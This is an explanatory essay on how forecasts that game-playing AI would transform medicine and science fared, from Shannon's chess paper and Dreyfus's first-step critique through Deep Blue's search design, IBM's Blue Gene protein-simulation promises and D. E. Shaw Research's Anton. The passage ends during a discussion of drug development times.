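# Predictions that game-playing AI would transform medicine, robotics and science, from Deep Blue to AlphaGo and after

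## What people infer when a machine wins a game

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York by 3½ games to 2½. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 in Philadelphia the year before. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by 4 games to 1. Go is an old Asian board game in which two players surround territory with stones. After each match, companies and commentators said the winning methods would soon be useful in medicine, robotics and science.

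Such forecasts rest on three separate claims. The first is that the technique that won the game will work on other tasks. The second is that the machine has some general ability that the game merely displayed. The third is that useful results are close. Overextrapolation means inferring more from a win than it supports, either about other tasks or about how soon someone will solve them.

Suppose a program wins at chess by looking ahead through moves and replies, and its makers promise computers that can draw up a hospital's staff rota. People might infer that the method will work for rotas, that the machine has general ability, or that rota software will arrive soon, and any one of these can be true without the others. If engineers adapt the look-ahead technique to rotas but take twenty years to get it working, only the claim about method was true, because the chess program could do nothing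 but play chess and the results came late. If the winner was instead a machine that could also read and reason about many things, with a chess routine attached, then it had general ability, but the chess routine would be no help with rotas and the machine's own attempts at them might stay too unreliable to use for years. If a rival firm sells good rota software the next spring, using ordinary scheduling methods and no general machine, only the claim about timing holds.

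Each claim also needs its own test, and a match provides none of them. Checking the method requires applying it to a second task, and checking the machine requires giving it unfamiliar work without rebuilding it. The timing can only be checked by waiting.

### Why chess looked like a way in

The hope is as old as computer chess. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, granted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that its solution would act as a wedge for greater ones. Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, named eight kinds of machine that might follow:

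- machines for designing filters and equalizers
- machines for designing relay and switching circuits
- machines that route telephone calls by individual circumstances instead of fixed patterns
- machines for symbolic, non-numerical mathematics
- machines that translate from one language to another
- machines for strategic decisions in simplified military operations
- machines that orchestrate a melody
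- machines capable of logical deduction

He believed that all of them were possible "in the immediate future".

Shannon grouped these tasks with chess because in all of them the machine handles things other than numbers, proceeds by general principles and a good deal of trial and error, and gives answers that are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong. These shared features give reasonable support to the claim about method. He started with chess because he thought it was about the right difficulty, neither trivial nor hopeless, and because its rules sharply define the permitted moves and the goal, and its discrete structure suits a digital computer. Translation lacks the last two advantages, so a program that depends on them may be of little use there.

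His remaining reason was that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that could play it well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, went further in 1958, writing that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* describes the general inference that a computer able to play chess might also solve other problems that seemed to need human intelligence. Barbara Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007) reports that many early researchers worked on intellectual pursuits such as chess in the hope that the lessons would carry over to vision and language.

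Kasparov also assumed that a machine able to win at chess would have much broader abilities, but he concluded that no machine would win. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he thought impossible. Deep Blue later beat him without being able to do any of those other things, so both his prediction and the assumption behind it were wrong.

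### Dreyfus and the first step

The best-known early critic of this reasoning was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He began with a 1957 talk in which Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Three years later, the chess program Simon wrote with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A computer eventually beat the world champion, forty years after the talk.

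Dreyfus saw a recurrent pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty, and machine translation was his clearest case. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that converted text piece by piece, and many of them thought a working translator was close. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million over the next decade without getting one. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that the early progress had misled people because the many problems researchers had solved were the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

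Dreyfus compared such researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. The man can report steady progress until he reaches the top, but then he can climb no further. Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. A first step may not lead toward the goal at all, and the quality of the step is no evidence that it does.

This objection shows only that a conclusion does not follow from a success, but Dreyfus also wanted to show that the conclusion was false. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and held that digital computers could cope with two: rote association, and simple formal systems such as noughts and crosses or draughts. He thought they could manage chess and Go, which are formal but too large to calculate completely, only to a small extent, and that everyday language and ill-defined problems were out of reach. The AI researcher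 Seymour Papert replied in a 1968 essay, reproduced in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus was treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Later progress in chess and Go supports Papert's complaint over Dreyfus's forecast. The point about first steps still holds, because it never depended on what computers would eventually be able to do.

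### Chess and other abilities in people

People expect a chess champion to be clever in other ways because of their experience with other people, and psychologists have measured how far this holds for humans. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of .24 with four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here about 6%. The average correlation with full-scale IQ was only .10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was based on six results and rises to .24 when one group of elite young players is excluded.

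The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was stronger among young players (.32) than among adults (.11). Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution about this gap because all the adults were ranked players, while most of the young players were not. Ranked players differ less from one another in strength, which by itself weakens a correlation.

None of this shows whether chess makes people smarter or attracts people who are already smart. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have spent years on that question. They study what psychologists call far transfer, when a skill learned in one field carries over to another that is only loosely related. Their first pooled estimate, in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), looked encouraging. They found that chess lessons raised pupils' scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics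 and 0.25 in reading. A gain of 0.34 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

But *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) points out that only one of those trials gave the comparison group a new activity of its own, and the effect there was smaller, at 0.10. In the other trials, the excitement of something new or the teachers' expectations could explain the gain.

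Sala and Gobet then ran two trials with the missing comparison, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). The first involved 233 Italian primary-school pupils, whose classes had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts or only their usual lessons. On a mathematics test marked out of six, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for the usual lessons, differences that chance could easily explain. In the second trial, with 52 pupils, chess or Go replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class that kept its ordinary lessons 2.60. With only one class in each group, this is weak evidence that Go does harm, but there was no sign of benefit from either game. A much larger British trial, discussed in the same paper, compared 1,965 pupils who had a year of chess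 lessons with 1,900 who had none. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups' results in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy showed no difference.

The most recent estimate, from Gobet and Sala (2022) in *Cognitive Training*, is lower still. They put the far-transfer effect of chess at 0.13 across nine samples, and at 0.01 when they included only samples with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Only three samples had such a group, too few to be conclusive on their own, but the results were the same for music lessons, video games and memory training. This is probably because an expert's skill consists largely of specific knowledge. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces that occur only on a chessboard.

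These findings don't show whether a chess machine must be narrow, because the correlation describes how abilities vary together among people, who all have the same sort of brain. A person who plays chess draws on memory, attention and reasoning that also serve for reading and arithmetic, so skill at one is some evidence, if weak, of skill at another. Deep Blue had no such shared abilities, so even a correlation of .9 in people would be no evidence about it. It also chose its moves differently. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud in 1938, Hoekenga recounts, he found that grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but examined better ones. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. Its play was of similar strength but came from a different process, and that process would have to be useful outside chess for the machine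 to succeed at other work.

### How a program searches and learns

Judging whether Deep Blue's method might be useful elsewhere requires knowing how it worked. It relied on fast tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies to choose the best next move. In a small example from Shannon, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine resulting positions. A formula scores each position from White's side, mainly by counting pieces: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

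A perfect player would calculate every line of play to the end of the game. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines, which a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to work through. Practical programs therefore stop early and use the scoring formula. Even so, the method depends on the game. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", observed that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the chess move tree (quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page).

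Tree search also needs a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action, so that a machine can test actions without taking them in the world. The rules of a board game provide a simulator that is exact and takes little compute to run.

In the February 1950 issue of Scientific American, Shannon wrote that the chief weakness of his chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that carry the right answer, such as X-ray images with a doctor's diagnosis or Go positions with the move an expert chose. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions without being told the right one, receives a reward signal that reflects how well it did, and comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Self-play applies this to games. The program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and the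 result of each game serves as the reward. AlphaGo combined learning from human games, self-play and tree search.

*The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), makes the best general case that methods from game-playing AI carry over to other fields. He argues that search and learning are the two kinds of technique that keep improving as computers get faster, and that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision they overtook programs built on researchers' own knowledge. The record he cites is strong, but "search and learning" covers so much that almost any later success in AI would count in favour of his thesis. A forecast that Deep Blue's kind of search would help to design drugs is much narrower, and it could be wrong even if Sutton is right. The game method therefore has to mean the particular technique that won, which was fast tree search for Deep Blue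 and learned networks with self-play and tree search for AlphaGo.

### Four verdicts on a forecast

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts, based on whether the predicted result exists and what produced it. The verdict is "arrived by the game method" if the result exists and came mainly from the technique that won the game. It is "arrived by another route" if a different technique produced the result, which means the forecaster was right about the result but wrong about the reason for expecting it. It is "arrived in part" if only a piece of the promised result exists, such as a tool that handles one narrow version of the task, or a drug that has reached trials but not general use. It is "not arrived" if the result was still missing in December 2026, even if work towards it was promising.

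## Deep Blue in 1997 and the uses IBM foretold

Deep Blue was an IBM RS/6000 SP computer with chess hardware added to it. IBM also sold the RS/6000 SP to businesses and laboratories, and its many processors could work on parts of a problem at the same time. The added hardware could only play chess, and it did most of the searching that beat Kasparov. IBM's forecasts after the match were mainly about the RS/6000 SP.

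### How Deep Blue chose a move

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), by three of the machine's builders, is the main technical account. The 1997 version had 30 processors with 16 chess chips each, 480 in all. One processor, the master, searched the first few moves and replies and sent the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to the chips. The chips usually searched another four or five plies (a ply is one move by one side) and scored the resulting positions.

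Deep Blue saved work by using alpha-beta search, a form of tree search that skips moves which cannot affect the program's choice. In Shannon's small example, White's first option is worth +1. If the program then finds a reply to White's second option that brings the score down to −7, it can ignore Black's other replies, because they could only make that option worse for White, who already has a better one.

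Deep Blue could search much deeper because it did not check every line. Campbell and colleagues report that its longer searches in the match averaged 126 million positions a second, and that the commonly quoted 200 million was typical only of quiet positions. At 126 million a second, it could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a move. With 30 legal moves in each position, a program that checked every line would use up 23 billion positions after seven plies. Deep Blue's three-minute searches reached an average of 12.2 plies across the whole tree.

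Deep Blue searched some lines much further than others. Strong players look very far ahead in forced sequences, such as a series of checks that each allow only one sensible reply, and the designers wanted Deep Blue to do the same. The program gave credit for forced moves along a line, and once one side had built up enough, it searched that line one or more plies further. A single forced move rarely earned enough credit, because extending every such line in full would have made the search practically endless. In tests on a smaller version of the machine, the builders estimated that a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some lines for as many as 40.

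The chips scored positions by recognising about 8,000 features and adding up their values. A simple feature might be a particular piece on a particular square. A more complex one concerned rooks, which are stronger on a column with no pawns in the way. If a pawn blocked the column but could capture something, and so might soon leave, the chip gave the rook about half the value it would have had on a clear column. This rule was critical in the second game of the match. The team set most of the values by hand and spent most of the time between the two matches on this part of the machine. A learning program helped set only the values for the pawns that shelter the king.

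Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and a summary of 700,000 past games steered Deep Blue towards moves that strong players had favoured. Once five or fewer pieces remained, the program could look up whether a position was lost.

### Which parts could do other work

The chips had no use outside chess. Their move generator was an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, laid out like a chessboard, and they scored positions on features such as rooks, pawns and king safety. The team could not add a new chess feature to the hardware without making a new chip. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, end with the question of whether the design could put a world champion on a PC.

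Alpha-beta search works for other two-player games, but it relies on an opponent who wants the opposite result. Many of the tasks IBM named have no opponent. Molecular dynamics, for example, simulates how atoms move by calculating the forces between them, shifting each atom a tiny distance and repeating the calculation. The simulation doesn't choose between moves, so it has none that it could skip because an opponent would prevent them.

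The RS/6000 SP could run such a simulation, like any other program written for it, but Deep Blue was unremarkable as a general computer. IBM's current history page, *Deep Blue*, gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion arithmetic operations a second. An old copy of Wikipedia ranks it 259th among the world's supercomputers in June 1997. The chess chips contributed nothing to that ranking, which measured general arithmetic.

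Experience in making many processors work together might still have carried over, and IBM said gaining it was the project's purpose. Three weeks after the 1996 match, the team spoke to Scientific American for John Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Marcy Holle, an IBM spokeswoman, called chess the perfect model for understanding parallel processing and applying it elsewhere. C. J. Tan, the team's manager, said they would stop when they had learned enough from chess to improve their understanding of parallel processing.

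The technical record gives this only limited support. Each of Deep Blue's chips could search at least 2 million positions a second, giving the machine a theoretical capacity of at least 960 million, but it averaged 126 million. Tree search is hard to divide among processors because alpha-beta requires the result of one move to determine what to skip among the others. Campbell and colleagues estimated the full machine's efficiency at roughly 8 to 12 per cent, and acknowledged that the team had left the parallel search code largely unchanged between the two matches.

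Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata attributed Deep Blue's improvement since its earlier defeat mainly to chess knowledge. They estimated that doubling the machine's speed had added only a fraction of a ply to its search. If they were right, Deep Blue won the rematch mainly because of its chess knowledge, which was the part of the machine least useful for anything else.

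### The forecasts of 1997

Within two days of the win, Tan cited financial modelling as a real problem that the same parallel processing could solve, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After Chess Romp, Deep Blue's Makers Mull Their Next Move*, but gave no date for when this would happen.

The boldest forecast was that the technology behind the chess machine would cut the average time needed to develop a drug from 12 years to about six. Down To Earth's *Deeper Blue's next move* reported it on 30 July 1997. IBM expected scientists to have the computing power within two years and to use it early on to look for possible cures for common cancers. Meeting that deadline would have shown little, because IBM had forecast millions of calculations a second and Deep Blue already performed billions. Halving development time would have been a real advance, but faster simulation was not enough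 to achieve it. A better computer might help chemists choose a compound, but trials in patients would take as long as before.

Down To Earth's one specific example was MD-Grape II, a 5,000-processor machine that IBM was to deliver to the Japanese research institute Riken by March 1999. Drug companies' computers took a month or two to simulate a billionth of a second in the life of 1,000 atoms, and the new machine would supposedly handle a million atoms in a day. But the MD-Grape design did not come from Deep Blue; RIKEN BDR traces it to GRAPE, hardware built to calculate gravity. RIKEN BDR's *Taking on the world with a unique computer* (2023) dates the design's development to before 1990. Engineers could adapt GRAPE to molecules because gravity and molecular simulations both involve forces between pairs of particles.

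Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, made a more careful case for specialised chips in an interview with the Dutch trade paper Computable after the match. He said a chess move takes only a few bytes to describe, and chemistry was similar because most atoms stay in place while a few change before the next simulation. The comparison suits a chemist trying out variants of a molecule better than it suits molecular dynamics, where all the atoms move. The team planned to add chips designed for one task to a general computer, which could speed up some calculations a hundredfold. Each new task would need its own expensive chips. Computable also reported that a small SP for picking investments was in testing, and that it worked by calculating three or four moves ahead. Of the uses people named in 1997, this was the closest to the chess method, but the paper named no customer and gave no results.

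In August, Simon and Munakata published a much longer list of uses. Besides molecular dynamics and financial risk, it included earthquake prediction, medical diagnosis, machine-assisted operations and autonomous vehicles for hazardous places. But they expected these to come from the whole range of AI methods, not just Deep Blue's. They also warned that speed could not solve complex problems without knowledge, and wanted future systems to learn that knowledge themselves.

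Tan returned to the subject in December at a conference in Bangalore. Rediff's *Deep Blue masters looking for new work* (1997) reported that IBM wanted to develop commercial uses in molecular dynamics, financial risk assessment and data mining (finding patterns in large databases). Tan again gave no deadline, and the technology he had in mind was the RS/6000.

### One name for two machines

The same Rediff article confused the chess machine with IBM's commercial RS/6000 computers. It credited Deep Blue with work done by other computers in the RS/6000 family: powering Pathfinder, the spacecraft then on Mars, locating oil wells, forecasting the weather, simulating nuclear explosions and carrying out clinical tests for drug companies. It also wrongly described "Deep Blue" as the code name under which IBM had developed the RS/6000.

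Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues explained in IndustryWeek in 1997 that IBM had not developed the SP to beat Kasparov, that more than 2,800 sites used similar systems, and that the company had added custom chips for the match. They also argued that examining up to 50 billion chess positions in three minutes was the kind of performance that data mining, weather forecasting and drug research needed. But that performance came from the custom chips, which an ordinary SP did not have.

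Writers continued to confuse other IBM computers with Deep Blue. When the American company Structural Bioinformatics began using an SP for drug research, Computable called the machine "SBI's Deep Blue". It was an ordinary computer, but it could process 16 proteins a minute, ten times as many as the company's previous system. Nine years after the match, *Deep Blue to battle cancer* (Arellano, 2006) described an IBM p595 server that researchers in Toronto were using to study how proteins interact, and called it directly related to Deep Blue. One reader replied "It's NOT Deep Blue" when a chess website reposted the story.

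People even lost track of the original machine. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* said the machine's two racks were in two different museums, but also that United Airlines had bought one of them.

### From Deep Blue to deep computing

In May 1999 IBM set up a research programme to pursue these wider hopes. Miller (1999), in *IBM opens Deep Computing Institute*, relayed a news report that IBM had announced it on 24 May with a budget of $29 million. Enterprise Systems Journal's *IBM Establishes Deep Computing Institute* (1999) explained that "deep computing" combined supercomputer-scale processing with sophisticated algorithms and covered optimisation, simulation and pattern discovery. According to Martin (1999), in *IBM's Deep Computing Institute Combines Best of Both Worlds*, IBM committed more than 120 scientists and technologists, and the first projects were to include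 scheduling airline staff and modelling the weather.

William Pulleyblank, the mathematician who directed the institute, presented it as the next step after Kasparov's defeat. But the examples in Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep* needed little of Deep Blue's technology. Airline scheduling did not require a parallel computer. Problems that had once taken many hours on a powerful mainframe now took minutes on a laptop, and much of the gain came from better algorithms. Pulleyblank said that a good algorithm could bring a thousandfold improvement in an afternoon, as much as faster chips would bring in 15 years.

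IBM still gives Deep Blue itself much of the credit. On its history page, IBM says that Deep Blue's architecture was widely used in financial modelling and that the machine helped the pharmaceutical industry develop new drugs, but it names no bank, drug or product. If "architecture" means many processors working in parallel, that design came from the SP, which deserves the credit. If it means a general computer with specialised chips, the nearest example from 1997 is the investment machine that was still being tested. IBM's further claim that advanced computers can dramatically cut drug development times is about computers in general. Its later work on proteins used a different machine, Blue Gene.

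The page is also unreliable on simpler facts. It lists 32 processors for Deep Blue, but the builders counted 30. It also states that a 1961 supercomputer performed fewer than 500 arithmetic operations a second, although it lists a 1957 IBM machine at 42,000 instructions a second. Its claims about finance and drugs are unsupported because it names no specific case.

### What IBM denied and what McCarthy objected to

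IBM never claimed that Deep Blue had general intelligence. "This chess project is not AI," Tan told Horgan in 1996, and Campbell added that playing chess did not mean a computer could think. IBM's forecasts therefore depended on Deep Blue's methods soon being useful outside chess.

IBM's website answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that Deep Blue's method, alpha-beta search with a scoring formula, was among the oldest in AI. He suspected IBM denied using AI for marketing reasons, since the field had a bad name for failing to deliver on its early promises.

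Other computer scientists were just as cautious about general ability. Paul Rosenbloom of the University of Southern California wanted to build a robot that worked like a person, able to hold a conversation and vacuum a house without bumping into things. He and others told The Christian Science Monitor that this was decades, perhaps centuries, away. But cautious predictions could also be wrong. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling students only a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

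In *AI as Sport* (1997), published in Science less than a month after the match, John McCarthy complained that chess had stopped teaching researchers much about intelligence. He recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod calling chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly geneticists use to study heredity. McCarthy thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced a little science and very fast flies.

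McCarthy thought programs would need three human methods for harder problems. People consider only the promising moves, they reject a move when a similar one has already failed in a similar position, and they divide the board into regions to analyse separately. Some early programs used the first two methods, but programmers dropped them as computers became fast enough to win without them. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess by dividing up the board, but existing programs could not search deeply.

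This is a little unfair to Deep Blue, whose builders gave up about two plies of general search depth so that it could follow forced lines. But choosing those lines depended on chess knowledge, so it does little to support the forecasts about drugs and finance. McCarthy's point about considering fewer moves has some support, since Campbell and colleagues later granted that cutting more of them might have improved their search significantly. He was less accurate about Go, which he said absolutely required dividing the board into parts, because AlphaGo had no separate step for doing so.

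McCarthy also blamed how research is funded. In the 1970s he told a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's chess program contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that big companies now found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research, and Down To Earth likewise described the match as a marketing ploy for technology that IBM planned to release. Before Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1989) had already complained in a draft that chess programming was more like a sport and a business than a science. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical personal computers, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

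## IBM's protein computer and Watson in the hospital, 1999 to 2022

IBM twice tried to follow a famous victory with results in medicine. In December 1999 it announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer for simulating proteins, which it advertised as 1,000 times more powerful than Deep Blue. In 2011 its question-answering system Watson won the American television quiz Jeopardy!, and IBM then sold the technology to hospitals for advice on cancer treatment.

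### What IBM promised for Blue Gene

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to function. Faulty folding contributes to diseases such as Alzheimer's and cystic fibrosis. IBM planned to spend $100 million over five years building a machine that could simulate folding. In the press release, reproduced in *Blue Matter* (Germain, 2005), IBM said it planned for the machine to perform more than a quadrillion operations a second, and that learning how proteins fold should help medical researchers work towards potential cures.

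If a quadrillion operations a second was 1,000 times Deep Blue's speed, Deep Blue performed a trillion. That is nearly 90 times the speed at ordinary arithmetic given on IBM's history page, so IBM had presumably included the work of the chess chips in its comparison.

IBM's executives talked about medicine more freely than its engineers did. Salon's *Blue Gene* quoted Paul Horn, the head of IBM Research, predicting that a computer in a doctor's office would "one day" analyse a tissue sample, identify the pathogen and instantly prescribe a treatment suited to the patient's genes. Tech Monitor reported that IBM thought Blue Gene could potentially find cures for cancer and AIDS. It added that nobody should expect a cure overnight, because simulating one protein of standard size would take a year of continuous running. Samuel Landry, a biochemist at Tulane University, told Salon that computer-predicted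 protein structures good enough for drug design were still a long way off.

The project's technical plan was more modest. In *Blue Gene*, Allen, Almasi and colleagues (2001) named two main goals, which were to better understand the mechanisms of protein folding and to explore new designs for computers with very many processors. They expected to run simulations orders of magnitude larger than existing machines allowed. Neither goal was to develop a treatment, and knowing how a protein folds is at best an early step towards one.

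### Why simulating a protein takes so long

Blue Gene was to use molecular dynamics, which IBM had named in 1997 as a use for its computers. The program calculates the force on every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, using a set of approximate formulas called a force field. It then uses Newton's laws to find where each atom will be a moment later, and repeats the calculation from the new positions.

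That moment has to be shorter than the fastest motion in the system, which is the vibration of atoms bonded to each other. Suits, Pitman and colleagues, in *Overview of molecular dynamics techniques and early scientific results*, put the usual step at about one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Proteins typically take microseconds to milliseconds to fold. Simulating 100 microseconds in steps of one femtosecond takes 100 billion steps:

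100 microseconds ÷ 1 femtosecond = 10⁻⁴ s ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ s = 10¹¹ steps

Each step is also a large calculation. *Blue Matter, An Application Framework for Molecular Simulation on Blue Gene* (Fitch, Germain and colleagues, 2003) puts a folded protein of 200 amino acids and its surrounding water at about 30,000 atoms. That makes about 450 million pairs of atoms. Programs save time by calculating the forces between nearby atoms directly and estimating the more distant electrical forces on a grid, but they still have to repeat the calculation 100 billion times.

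Computerworld New Zealand reported that the first model would be a protein of 324 amino acids and the run would take a year. To complete 100 billion steps in a year, a computer must do about 3,200 every second.

Adding processors has a limited benefit because they can share only the work within a step, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. For measurements from 2005, Germain's team simulated rhodopsin, a light-sensing protein of the eye, in a piece of cell membrane, about 43,000 atoms in all. Each step took 3.9 milliseconds with 4,096 nodes (a node is one chip with its memory) and 3.1 milliseconds with 16,384, when there were fewer than three atoms per node. Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues explained in *Progress in Scaling Biomolecular Simulations to Petaflop Scale Platforms* that the grid calculation, which needs data from across the machine, had become the bottleneck.

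The computer took 3.1 milliseconds to calculate each step, which covered two femtoseconds of simulated time. At that rate, it could simulate 55 nanoseconds in a day and would have needed five years to reach 100 microseconds.

### What IBM built

The machine IBM announced in 1999 was to have a million very simple processors, 32 to a chip. *Simplicity makes for superfast computing* (Peterson, 1999) reported that IBM had cut the number of built-in commands from several hundred to 57. IBM then changed the design, and Blue Gene/L, the first of the family, used two fairly conventional processors on each chip. NERSC's *Blue Gene/L* reports that the project widened into a line of more general-purpose computers. In 2003 IBM was already looking for users in climate research, finance, weapons research and earthquake prediction, according to *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003).

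Blue Gene/L was a great success as a computer. A quarter-sized version ranked first in the world in November 2004, just inside the five years, at about 71 trillion operations a second. The full machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had 65,536 nodes and a theoretical peak of 360 trillion, a little over a third of the speed IBM had announced. Its low power use influenced later supercomputers, and IBM says the Blue Gene family has been used for work on subjects including climate, car batteries and radioactive decay.

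IBM did simulate proteins, but on a much smaller scale than the announcement had suggested. Fitch and Rayshubskiy's team describes 26 rhodopsin simulations of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) each, and two longer ones totaling 3.5 microseconds. The simulations followed the movements of a protein that had already folded.

The study closest to the original aim concerned lysozyme, an enzyme from egg white. Experiments had shown that changing one of its 129 amino acids makes the protein lose its shape much more easily, which was puzzling because that amino acid sits on the surface. Zhou, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2008), in *Massively parallel molecular dynamics simulations of lysozyme unfolding*, simulated the normal and altered proteins in a strong urea solution, which makes proteins unfold. Most of the simulations covered a microsecond. At the end, the normal protein had kept 33 per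 cent of the contacts between amino acids in its folded form, and the altered one had kept 21 per cent. The simulations suggested that the replaced amino acid normally forms a bridge between two of its neighbours. This is a useful explanation of the experimental result, but it concerns how a protein unfolds and is far from the development of a drug.

*Blue Gene, Progeny of IBM's Chess Champ, Deep Blue*, published by Insurance-Canada.ca ten years after the match, presents the parallel computing "pioneered by Deep Blue" as the foundation of Blue Gene. That gives the chess project too much credit, since IBM was already selling parallel computers before Deep Blue won. Both were IBM projects that took on grand challenges, and IBM promoted them in the same publicity campaign.

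### Anton

The long simulations came from D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, which built a computer called Anton solely for molecular dynamics. The first full machine began running in October 2008. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues reported a simulation of 1,031 microseconds. The longest previously published simulation they could find was 10 microseconds, and the longest on Blue Gene/L was 2. Anton could simulate more than 15 microseconds in a day.

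Anton had only 512 nodes, but it was fast because its designers fitted the chips and the calculation to each other. An ordinary processor running a popular simulation program spent 64 per cent of its time calculating forces between nearby atoms. The designers gave each Anton chip 32 circuits that did little else. They then shifted more of the calculation to those circuits by treating more pairs of atoms as near neighbours and using a coarser grid for the rest. This change almost doubled the running time on an ordinary processor but cut it by more than half on Anton. Messages between Anton's nodes also took tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in an ordinary cluster of computers.

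In 1997, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team expected specialised chips to bring roughly a hundredfold gain. Shaw and colleagues later estimated that Anton was faster than the best general-purpose machines by about that much. Campbell was right about how much such chips could speed up molecular simulation, but this doesn't show that Anton came out of computer chess, since the GRAPE computers had taken the same approach earlier. IBM instead made Blue Gene more general.

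In 2011 Anton did what IBM had set out to do, on a smaller scale. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen 2011) describes simulations of 12 proteins, most of which folded by themselves into the shapes that experiments had found. One proved unstable, so the team used a relative with the same overall structure. The simulations covered about 8 milliseconds of simulated time and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events, and most of the proteins followed a single main route. But the team had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast, and the largest had 80 amino acids, a quarter of the length of the one IBM had planned to start with. The forecast that computers would simulate folding had therefore come only partly true.

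Drug designers mostly need to know a protein's final shape, which a program can predict without simulating how the protein folds. Even on Blue Gene, the record for such predictions was set with different software, a structure-prediction program called Rosetta. *SDSC Helps Speed High-Tech Drug Design* (Mueller, 2006) described how researchers ran Rosetta on 40,000 of the machine's processors and finished in under three hours a task that had previously taken weeks. The decisive advance came later from AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind. John Jumper, who led that work, had earlier co-written *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010), a paper on Anton's first long simulations.

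### Did drug development become twice as fast?

If the 1997 forecast had come true, the average drug would now take about six years to develop. In two surveys of drug companies, the economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen measured a large part of development, the time from the first test in people to approval for sale. The average was 90.3 months in *The price of innovation* (2003) and 96.8 months, or just over eight years, in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016).

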